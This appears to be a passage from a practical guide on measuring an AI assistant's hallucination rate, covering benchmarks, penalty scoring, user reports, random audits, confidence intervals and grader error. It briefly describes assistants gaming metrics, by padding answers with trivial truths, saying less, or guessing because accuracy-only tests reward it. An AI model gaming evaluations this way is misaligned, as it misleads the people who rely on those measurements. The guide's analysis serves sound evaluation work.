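If each answer makes ten claims and 1% of claims are false, 9.6% of answers contain an error. For fewer than 1% of answers to contain an error, the assistant could get no more than about one claim in a thousand wrong.

Real errors are not independent. In 2025 OpenAI published rates of both kinds for ChatGPT's production traffic, meaning real use of the product, with web browsing switched on:

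| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These models are now old, but the relation between the columns is still useful. At o3's rate of false claims and nearly nine claims per answer, the formula predicts an error in 70% of its answers. OpenAI's figure was lower, at 22%, partly because it counted only major errors and probably also because errors cluster in the same answers. The columns also rank the models differently, since GPT-4o had slightly more false claims than o3 but fewer answers with a major one.

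The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of false claims fell by 65% and the share of answers with a major false claim fell by 78%. A supplier that can choose its measure after seeing the results will presumably report the larger figure.

An assistant can lower its rate of false claims without becoming more accurate by padding its answers with obvious truths. It can likewise lower its rate of faulty answers by saying less in each one. The organisation should track the average number of claims per answer to detect either tactic.

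#### When the answer-level rate is lower

The rate per answer can also fall below the rate per claim. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each and checked whether the software packages they named existed. Packages are ready-made components that programmers download from a public registry. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 3.63% of the packages it named, but only 2.34% of its replies contained an invented package.

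The second figure is lower because its denominator includes every reply, and many replies contain no package that could be wrong. Refusals have the same effect:

| Model | Invented, out of package mentions | Replies with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
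| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate of the five models per package mention but the lowest per reply, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Excluding refusals, about 3.1% of its replies contain an invented package, which puts it third.

The source of the questions changed the ranking too. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate per mention of the five on prompts taken from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other questions, but it had the highest or tied for the highest on prompts written by a language model. An organisation that has a model write its test questions to save money could therefore choose the wrong product.

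Churilov's November 2026 version replaces all the figures in earlier versions, which relied on outdated package lists. Checking the names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

### Tests of recall and tests of faithfulness

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without help. The staff assistant instead retrieves documents and should answer from them, so the relevant measure is how often it adds to the supplied text or contradicts it.

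Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that researchers have confused hallucination with factual error. They reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. For example, if a model trained on data up to September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, the answer "Tokyo" is false but isn't a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If a user asks where the 2024 games took place according to a document that gives Cape Town, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games were in Paris.

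Their distinction helps developers decide whether to supply more knowledge or change how the model behaves. A buyer usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so the practical choice for a target sheet is whether to measure if answers are true or if the supplied document supports them.

The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents. A program checks whether each summary contains anything the document doesn't support. According to Voss, the July 2026 edition listed hallucination rates of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a model from Mistral and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

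On this test the older and cheaper Gemini model did better than GPT-5.4. On recall they change places. GPT-5.4 had a net score of about 6 on the original AA-Omniscience, judging by The Decoder's report that GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher. Jackson and colleagues found only three models with a score above zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was not one of them. They described its factual answers as unreliable because it guessed so often. (They nevertheless chose a version of it as their grader, since a grader has the reference answer in front of it and does not need to recall anything.)

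The comparison is rough because the Vectara figures are second-hand and don't include effort settings. Its result makes sense, though, since summarising a page requires restraint more than knowledge. An organisation that chose its model from the recall ranking could end up with one that embellishes documents. Vectara's test is also limited, because it always gives the model the right document. The staff assistant must first find that document, and a faithful summary of the wrong policy would still pass a test like Vectara's.

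Neither kind of test measures how a model responds to a question that makes no sense. BullshitBench contains 100 nonsensical but plausible-sounding questions, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. A good reply rejects the premise. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 did so about 45% of the time, but GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation for each answer, did so only about 35% of the time. Staff also ask questions with false premises, such as how to claim an allowance that the organisation has abolished, so the test set should include a few.

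### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that doesn't know should always guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the example is a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none. OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA:

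| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. It also gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, explains hallucination in two parts. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and his colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

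Later training could teach the model to abstain on such facts. The second part of the argument is that it often doesn't, because developers tune models to do well on tests, and most of the influential tests give no credit for abstaining. On those tests, a model that always guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that never does. The paper therefore argues that adding a few hallucination tests would help little, and that the main tests should change their scoring.

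#### A penalty tied to a confidence level

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence level t in the instructions and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has a positive expected score when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p>t$$

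With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets t = 0, so any guess is worth making.

AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The same results give a different ranking under heavier penalties. The scores below are per 100 questions on version 1.1 and are approximate, because they come from rounded percentages:

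| Model and effort setting | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | 45 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 46 | 42 | 29 |

At t = 0.5, the most knowledgeable model clearly scores highest. At 0.75 the three are too close to separate, and at 0.9 the order reverses. This is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have abstained more often if its instructions had included the nine-point penalty for a mistake. The proposal therefore puts t in the instructions. AA-Omniscience's instructions are to answer if confident, without specifying how confident.

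#### Objections to penalty scoring

A model can score too well by refusing to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question on the original AA-Omniscience would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models. They consider this rare in practice, since even the model that answered least attempted 42% of the questions. An organisation can address the problem by setting a minimum share of questions that the assistant must answer correctly.

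The penalty also works only if the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be right. In the simulation described earlier, even a well-calibrated model had to withhold about half of its right answers to avoid most of its errors. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining doesn't add knowledge. Staff who see "I don't know" too often may go back to guessing for themselves.

No single value of t suits every question, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. For a programming task, a doubtful attempt may be welcome, because the programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. The formula at least requires the organisation to state how much worse an error is than no answer, whereas accuracy scoring treats the two as equally bad.

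Later results give the theory mixed support. Google's Gemini 4 models reached very low hallucination rates while accuracy-only tests were still common, so a developer evidently can train a model to abstain before the whole field changes its scoring. But Artificial Analysis had by then made non-hallucination part of its main ranking, which is close to what Kalai and his colleagues asked for. Nobody outside Google can say whether the ranking or Google's own initiative mattered more. The small models' results fit the theory better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicted that a small model might recognize its limits more easily, because a model with no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with a little has to judge which questions it can answer.

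### The same question on another day

These rates usually come from asking each question once. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, repeats easy questions in arithmetic, reading comprehension and logic, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned credit on 92.4% of the "question families". When one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. So on roughly 7% of the families, the best model could give the right answer but didn't do so reliably.

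*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports similar behaviour on questions that matter to the public. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of them, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, but the charity found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

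Full Fact also found answers that gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Every sentence in such an answer may be true for that part, but the answer can still mislead a reader elsewhere in the UK. A grader who checks claims one at a time could easily pass it, so graders need a rule for whether an answer is wrong when it omits a condition, such as where the rules apply.

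Individual answers can change between runs even when the overall score is stable. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models through their test ten times and found that the net score hardly moved, which is why Artificial Analysis runs it only once. With thousands of questions, the answers that change from wrong to right roughly cancel those that change from right to wrong. A stable score is enough for ranking models, but an organisation that wants to correct errors needs to know which questions they affect.

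Suppose an organisation asks its assistant 200 questions five times each and finds 30 wrong answers among the 1,000, a rate of 3%. Those errors could all come from six questions that the assistant gets wrong every time. Someone can then investigate those six and may find that an outdated policy or a missing document caused the errors. Or the errors could fall on 30 different questions, each wrong once in five attempts. Correcting documents is less likely to help in that case, and a single run would have caught only about six of the 30. The organisation should therefore report the share of questions with at least one wrong answer, which is 3% in the first case and 15% in the second, together with the number of repeats. More repeats can raise that share but not lower it. For example, a question that the assistant gets right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of at least one error in five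 attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred.

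## Interpreting hallucinations reported by users

The third line of the target sheet sets a target of user-reported hallucinations in under 1% of answers. Users probably don't report most errors, so this rate can be low even when the assistant is often wrong.

### From a wrong answer to a report

Suppose the staff assistant gives 100,000 answers in a quarter and 4% of them are wrong. Staff notice 25% of the wrong answers and report 5% of those. They also send 30 reports about correct answers, perhaps because they remember an older version of a policy.

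The organisation then switches to a second system that is wrong half as often. This system has a report button under every answer, while the first had a form on another page, so staff now report 15% of the errors they notice.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers that staff notice | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct reports | 50 | 75 |
| Mistaken reports | 30 | 30 |
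| All reports | 80 | 105 |
| Reports as a share of answers | 0.08% | 0.105% |

The better system looks about 30% worse. In practice the gap in reports would probably be wider, because a button that is easy to use also attracts mistaken reports. If mistaken reports also tripled, the second system would have 165 reports, more than twice as many as the first.

Both systems pass the 1% target with a great deal of room. The reported rate is

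$$\text{reported rate}=e\times n\times r+m$$

where e is the share of answers that are wrong, n is the share of wrong answers that users notice, r is the share of noticed errors that they report, and m is the number of mistaken reports per answer. For the first system, n × r is 0.25 × 0.05, or 1.25%. With 30 mistaken reports, it would have to get about 78% of its answers wrong before the reported rate reached 1%. The second system would have to get about 26% wrong.

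A limit on the number of reported hallucinations also creates a bad incentive. The organisation could meet it most easily by hiding the report button, and a team that made reporting simpler would be more likely to miss its target.

### Which errors people notice

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they have trouble recognizing a wrong one. They may notice the error if they know the subject, if the answer contradicts itself, or if something goes wrong later. Someone who gets a plausible but wrong deadline for a travel claim may learn of the error only when the finance department rejects the claim, and may not connect the rejection with the assistant.

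The share of errors that staff notice can also change while accuracy stays the same. If a new version of the first system wrote more convincingly, and staff noticed only 10% of its errors, correct reports would fall from 50 to 20. Total reports would drop from 80 to 50, and the organisation might well conclude that accuracy had improved.

App reviews give some idea of which errors people complain about. In *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected about 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features and sorted 350 complaints about hallucinations by type. In 38% of these complaints, the user said the app had stated something false. Another 25% were about nonsensical or irrelevant output, and 15% about invented details. The remaining 22% were about self-contradiction, endless repetition, malformed images and sudden changes of tone.

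Users can usually spot these faults without looking anything up, except for the false statements and invented details. The easily spotted faults make up 47% of the complaints. Even the study's example of a false statement, a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England, is obvious. This pattern is what one would expect if people mostly report the errors they can see, but reviews can't show how many subtler errors users missed.

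Some complaints would not count as hallucinations on the target sheet. For example, an assistant that starts using slang and emojis has annoyed its user without saying anything false or unsupported. A report form for staff should therefore include a field for what was wrong with the answer, and a reviewer should sort the responses before anyone counts them.

Questionnaires, such as the System Hallucination Scale (2026), can reach people who would never file a report. But like report buttons, they miss errors that users don't notice, so a good score may mean that the assistant is accurate or that it is persuasive. The usual checks on a questionnaire don't show which, because they test whether people answer related items consistently.

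### The 1.75% figure from app reviews

Massenon and colleagues also estimated how common such complaints are, and their figure of 1.75% is easy to mistake for a hallucination rate. They got there in three steps:

1. They kept reviews that mentioned AI with words such as "chatbot" or "generated". This left about 350,000 of the 3 million.
2. They searched those for phrases such as "made up", "gibberish" and "wrong info", which left about 20,000.
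3. Two researchers read 1,000 of the 20,000 and confirmed that 350 described a hallucination.

The 1.75% is 350 divided by 20,000. But nobody read the other 19,000 reviews, so the calculation treats every one of them as if it contained no complaint about a hallucination. The same 350 complaints give very different rates with other denominators:

| 350 confirmed complaints, as a share of | Result |
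|---|---|
| reviews that the researchers read (1,000) | 35% |
| reviews that passed both filters (20,000) | 1.75% |
| reviews that mentioned AI (350,000) | 0.1% |
| all reviews (3,000,000) | 0.012% |

Whether 35% is a fair estimate for all 20,000 reviews depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000, and the paper gives two incompatible accounts. According to one passage, they grouped the reviews by type of app and drew at random from each group. The 20,000 would then contain about 7,000 complaints, 20 times as many as the 1.75% figure implies. According to another passage, a program scored every review for suspicious phrases, related topics, negative tone and low star ratings, and the researchers took the 1,000 with the highest scores. In that case, the unread reviews probably contain a smaller share of complaints, and the true figure for the 20,000 lies somewhere between 1.75% and 35%.

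The paper's test of the program fits the random draw better. Of the reviews the program picked out, 65% were real complaints, and it found 78% of the complaints among the 1,000 reviews. If it had picked out all 1,000, those figures would have been 35% and 100%.

The selection method also affects other findings. Reviews with confirmed complaints averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI. If the program was more likely to select angry reviews with low ratings, it created part of that gap.

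Both methods give a share of reviews, so no row of the table measures how often the apps were wrong. One review may follow a single bad answer or a year of daily use, and many users never write one. The data also don't include the number of answers the apps gave. Massenon and colleagues caution that their figure describes only the filtered reviews, but they also use it to call hallucination a "low-frequency" error, a conclusion the data can't support.

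### How OpenAI uses flagged conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes a better use for user reports. The company collects ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors, removes identifying details, and tests new models on them. It reports two metrics:

- whether the new model's response contains any factual error;
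- whether the response repeats the specific error that the user flagged.

A model can repeat fewer of the errors that users flagged without making fewer errors overall, for example by replacing a wrong date with a wrong name. This may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, which made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

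OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged errors. The gains were largest at settings where the model does little reasoning before it replies. OpenAI was still running this evaluation in October 2026, when it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.

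OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. It attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

Taken literally, a 23% increase in the share of correct claims is possible only if no more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims on this set were correct. If 90% had been correct, for example, the increase would put GPT-5.5 above 100%. The company may instead have meant that the share of false claims fell by 23%. That seems more likely, though the literal reading is possible because the conversations were chosen for their errors. Anyone copying the figure into a supplier comparison would need to find out which the company meant.

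OpenAI warns that the flagged conversations are "not a representative slice of all production traffic". In the Astra card, it says it expects error rates on the set to be much higher than in ordinary use, and tells readers not to interpret them as rates in production. A buyer therefore can't compare these rates with the 1% on the target sheet, or with any other limit on errors in ordinary use.

#### A different figure from the same launch

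OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. These figures are easy to confuse with the user-flagged results, but they appear to measure how often a model misdescribes its own abilities. The page also reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to do this, which roughly matches the ratio between the two scores.

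In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune, Forlini (2026) reported that the benchmark figures changed twice during the launch. An early version of the page gave 4.2% and 12.2%, a later one gave 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI then restored the original figures. Within two days, Astra's apparent advantage went from about three times to nearly five times and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. That variation is larger than the total of 1% that the target sheet allows.

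Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out how much of a change is due to chance.

#### What flagged conversations show about change

The staff assistant's owner could build a similar set from staff reports. Such a set can show whether a new version still makes the mistakes people complained about. It is much weaker evidence that the new version makes fewer mistakes overall, for two reasons.

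Luck can distort a comparison based on reported errors. Suppose the organisation collects 100 wrong answers that staff reported and puts the same questions to a possible replacement for its AI assistant, which gets 50 of them wrong. The replacement seems to have halved the errors. But answers vary between attempts, and every question is in the set because the old assistant failed on it once. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the old assistant might also get only 50 wrong if it tried again. The organisation should therefore run both systems on the set again and compare those results.

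Rerunning both assistants doesn't remove the other bias. For example, the old assistant might be weak on travel rules and the replacement equally weak on pensions. Staff have reported the old assistant's travel errors, so the set is full of travel questions and has none about pensions. The replacement looks almost perfect on this set, and staff discover its pension errors only after it goes into use.

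This bias favours whichever model did not supply the flagged conversations. The cards refer only to users of "prior models". The comparison favoured GPT-5.6 if GPT-5.5's users flagged many of the conversations in the GPT-5.6 test, but it was more even if the flags came from users of much older models.

Users can also be wrong about the facts. If a user flagged a correct answer, a new model that gives the same answer would appear to repeat an error. The organisation should confirm each reported error before adding the question to the set.

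### Combining reports with a random audit

User reports are most useful for drawing attention, often within hours, to specific answers that may be wrong. A random check of a few hundred answers may miss a rare but serious fault. Someone should check every report, record whether the answer was wrong and find the cause. They should then search the assistant's records for other people who received the same answer, because a single outdated policy may have produced dozens of wrong answers even if staff reported only one.

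Silence is not evidence of accuracy, though, and to find out how often the assistant is wrong, the organisation has to grade answers that nobody reported. For the first system in the example, with its 80 reports, the work might go like this:

1. Reviewers check all 80 reports and find that 50 are correct.
2. They draw 1,000 answers at random from the 99,920 that nobody reported, and find 40 wrong.
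3. Four per cent of 99,920 is about 4,000. Adding the 50 confirmed reports gives about 4,050 wrong answers, or 4% of the total.
4. Staff reported 50 of those 4,050, which is about 1.2%, or one in 80.

With a sample of this size, the audit estimate is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, but it still shows that the error rate is about 50 times the reported rate of 0.08%.

After the switch to the second system, the organisation repeats the exercise. Reports have risen to 105, of which 75 are correct, but reviewers find only 20 wrong answers in a new sample of 1,000, an estimated error rate of about 2%. Staff are now reporting about 3.6% of wrong answers. Reports rose because staff reported a larger share of the errors, and the assistant probably became more accurate.

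#### Separating noticing from reporting

Comparing user reports with an audit gives only the share of wrong answers that users both notice and report. A share of 1.2% could mean that staff notice a quarter of the errors and report one in 20 of those, or that they notice 2% and report more than half of those. If staff notice errors but don't report them, a better reporting button will help. If they don't notice them, the organisation needs to make answers easier to check, for example by showing the relevant policy passage beside each one.

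The organisation can tell these apart by asking the 40 people who received wrong answers in the audit whether they doubted or checked them. The interviewer should ask this before revealing that the answer was wrong, since people who already know may persuade themselves that they had suspected it. The interviews should also include some people who received correct answers, so that being invited doesn't reveal that an answer was wrong. Afterwards, the interviewer should give the correct answer to anyone who got a wrong one.

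If ten of the 40 had noticed, the noticing rate would be about 25% and the reporting rate about 5%. With so few people, the true noticing rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%, but this estimate is still precise enough to distinguish the two explanations above.

#### Audits by a model developer

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, describes something close to this kind of audit. The company tested the model on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, whether or not anyone had complained, and used a second language model with web access to look for factual errors in the responses. According to Aigazine, a news site, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

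An assistant with that second rate would still meet the target on the invented sheet if users reported no more than about one in six of its faulty answers. The staff assistant's owner could copy the method but would need a different grader with access to the organisation's internal policies, because those aren't on the web.

The GPT-5.6 card describes how to run such a check before a release. OpenAI samples past conversations at random, has the new model write a new final reply to each, and labels the replies automatically. It uses the labels to predict how often the model will produce disallowed content or mislead users. It tested the method by making the same predictions for the older GPT-5.5 and comparing them with that model's real traffic. For misleading and similar behaviour, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a predicted rate of 1% might correspond to a real rate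 of 0.7% or 1.5%. OpenAI also notes that its automatic judge is less precise for fabricated facts than for other categories.

These conversations come only from users who allow the company to use their data, and those users' questions may differ from everyone else's. The staff assistant's owner would have the same problem if a department were left out because its questions are confidential, but could ask someone in that department to do the grading.

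With an audit in place, the third line of the sheet can measure errors directly:

- The target applies to the share of wrong answers, estimated from a random audit plus the confirmed reports.
- The number of reports has no upper limit. The organisation publishes it with the numbers of confirmed and mistaken reports.
- A reviewer checks every report within a stated time and looks for other people who received the same answer.
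- The estimated share of wrong answers that staff reported appears beside the error rate, so that readers can tell whether a fall in reports means fewer errors or less reporting.

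## Deciding how many answers to check and how far to trust the grader

A random audit measures the error rate among the answers checked, but a target covers every answer the assistant gives. The measured rate can be wrong because the sample contained unusually few errors, or because the person or model that graded it made mistakes. Either problem can shift the rate by more than the margin by which an assistant seems to meet its target.

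### The interval around a measured rate

Suppose the organisation replaces its limit on user reports with a ceiling of 2% wrong answers. Reviewers check 400 randomly chosen answers and find 4 wrong, a rate of 1%. But an assistant whose true rate was exactly 2% would get 4 or fewer wrong about one time in ten.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. If an evaluator calculated a 95% interval for each of many samples, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. When errors are rare, a good choice is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate p in n answers, it is

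$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Four errors in 400 answers give an interval from 0.4% to 2.5%. The upper end is above the ceiling, so the audit has not shown that the assistant meets it.

The formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), is unreliable when a sample contains only a few errors, as samples from a good assistant usually do. Here it gives an interval of 0.02% to 1.98%, which would let the assistant pass.

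A target should count as met only if the whole interval lies on the right side of the threshold, and as missed only if it all lies on the wrong side. With 400 answers and a 2% ceiling, the assistant meets the target if reviewers find at most 2 errors and misses it if they find 14 or more. A count from 3 to 13 is inconclusive. In the first example, where the reviewer found 38 of 40 citations sound, the interval runs from about 83% to 99%, so the true rate could be comfortably above a 95% target or far below it.

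Checking more answers narrows the interval. For a threshold t, the whole interval falls on the right side once n reaches about 3.84 × t(1−t)/(t−p)², so the required number depends heavily on how far the measured rate is from the threshold:

| Target | Measured rate | Items to check |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% of answers wrong | 1% | 750 |
| Under 1% of answers wrong | 0.5% | 1,500 |
| At least 95% of citations verified | 97% | 460 |
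| At least 95% of citations verified | 96% | 1,800 |

These numbers are minimums. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% will show a higher rate in about half of all samples, so it has only an even chance of passing with 750 answers. It needs about 1,300 for an 80% chance. The organisation should also decide how many answers to check before it starts. If reviewers keep adding answers until the interval falls below the threshold, the assistant is more likely to pass by chance.

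### What a sample without errors can show

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1−p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three: no errors in n checks still allows a true rate of up to about 3/n. A clean sample of 150 answers therefore allows a rate of up to 2%, and a clean sample of 300 allows up to 1%. (The rule puts the whole 5% risk at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval would reach about 3.7/n.)

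Confirming a very low rate takes a very large sample. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. To show that directly, someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding a severe hallucination. If they found one, they would have to check about 474,000 in total. At five minutes per output, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours.

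According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had announced generating more than 5.4 million summaries. A model could grade that many, but people would have to confirm each flag. At the advertised error rate, a grader that wrongly flagged just one sound output in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms for every real error.

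This arithmetic gives a hospital a reason to ask how Pieces arrived at its figure and whether the figure was right, though neither can be worked out from the arithmetic itself.

### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time so that its software could summarise each patient's condition and treatment for staff. The office alleged that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about accuracy and safety. Its investigation found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*, gives no alternative rate. It also quotes "<1 per 100,000" without a unit, so a reader can't tell whether the 100,000 are summaries,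 individual statements or something else.

Texas alleged violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces settled through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", paid nothing and denied any wrongdoing.

Pieces also disputed the office's description of the agreement. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said in a statement that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It said the agreement concerned only how it reported those rates within its own risk classification, which grades hallucinations by severity, and that no industry-wide classification existed for summaries of hospital patients' records. It also said that the agreement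 did not mention the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public.

The terms do deal with possible harm to patients, though. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, a law firm's summary, lists these obligations:

- When Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must disclose what the metric means and how anyone acting for it calculated the figure. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
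- It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy, its testing and monitoring methods, or the definitions of its metrics.
- It must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and harmful uses, including the risk of physical injury from an inaccurate output.

The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces said that the office could rescind it after one year on request. Nobody publicly established the true hallucination rate, so the case is not evidence that the product was inaccurate. The agreement's first obligation is the useful part for a target sheet. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes the clause, which covers "the method, procedure, or any other process" behind a published measurement. A buyer can ask for the same obligation in a contract without waiting for a regulator.

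### Why ten claims are not ten independent checks

The formulas above assume that each check is independent, but claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If the assistant retrieved last year's travel policy, most of what it wrote about travel may be wrong. Reviewers are tempted to check several claims from one answer because, once they have found the relevant policy, checking ten claims takes little longer than checking one.

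The usual adjustment is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the required sample. With k claims per answer, it is

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same answer. At ρ = 0, one false claim tells the reviewer nothing about the others. At ρ = 1, an answer's claims are either all true or all false.

Suppose reviewers check 400 claims, ten from each of 40 answers, and find 4 false. If the correlation between claims in the same answer (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 400 claims carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. The upper end of the confidence interval for the share of false claims rises from 2.5% to about 4.3%. To show that fewer than 2% of claims are false when the measured rate is 1%, reviewers would need about 2,100 claims from 210 answers, or 750 claims if each came from a different answer.

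The evaluator rarely knows ρ in advance, but can account for it by resampling whole answers. A program draws answers at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. It calculates the error rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Because each answer's claims stay together, the interval widens if errors cluster. Repeated runs of one question should also be kept together when resampling. The method needs a reasonable number of errors, because if the sample has none, every resample will have none too.

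### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

So far the grader has been perfect. Two numbers describe one that isn't. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that it marks as right. The observed error rate combines the errors it catches with its false alarms:

$$\text{observed}=\text{true}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

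Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. That paper defines a "positive" as a correct answer, so its sensitivity is what this section calls specificity. Anyone who copies the formula should check which definition of "positive" it uses.

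If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 marks 5% of answers as wrong, the estimated true error rate is 0.02/0.77, or 2.6%. In 10,000 answers, about 260 would be wrong, and the grader would flag 208 of them. It would also flag 292 of the 9,740 right answers, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes.

A grader's false alarms outnumber its missed errors when errors are rare, and the reverse is true when errors are common. For this grader, the two are equal at a true error rate of 13%. Below that rate, the grader overstates the assistant's error rate. An assistant that made no errors would have a measured error rate of 3% and fail a 2% ceiling.

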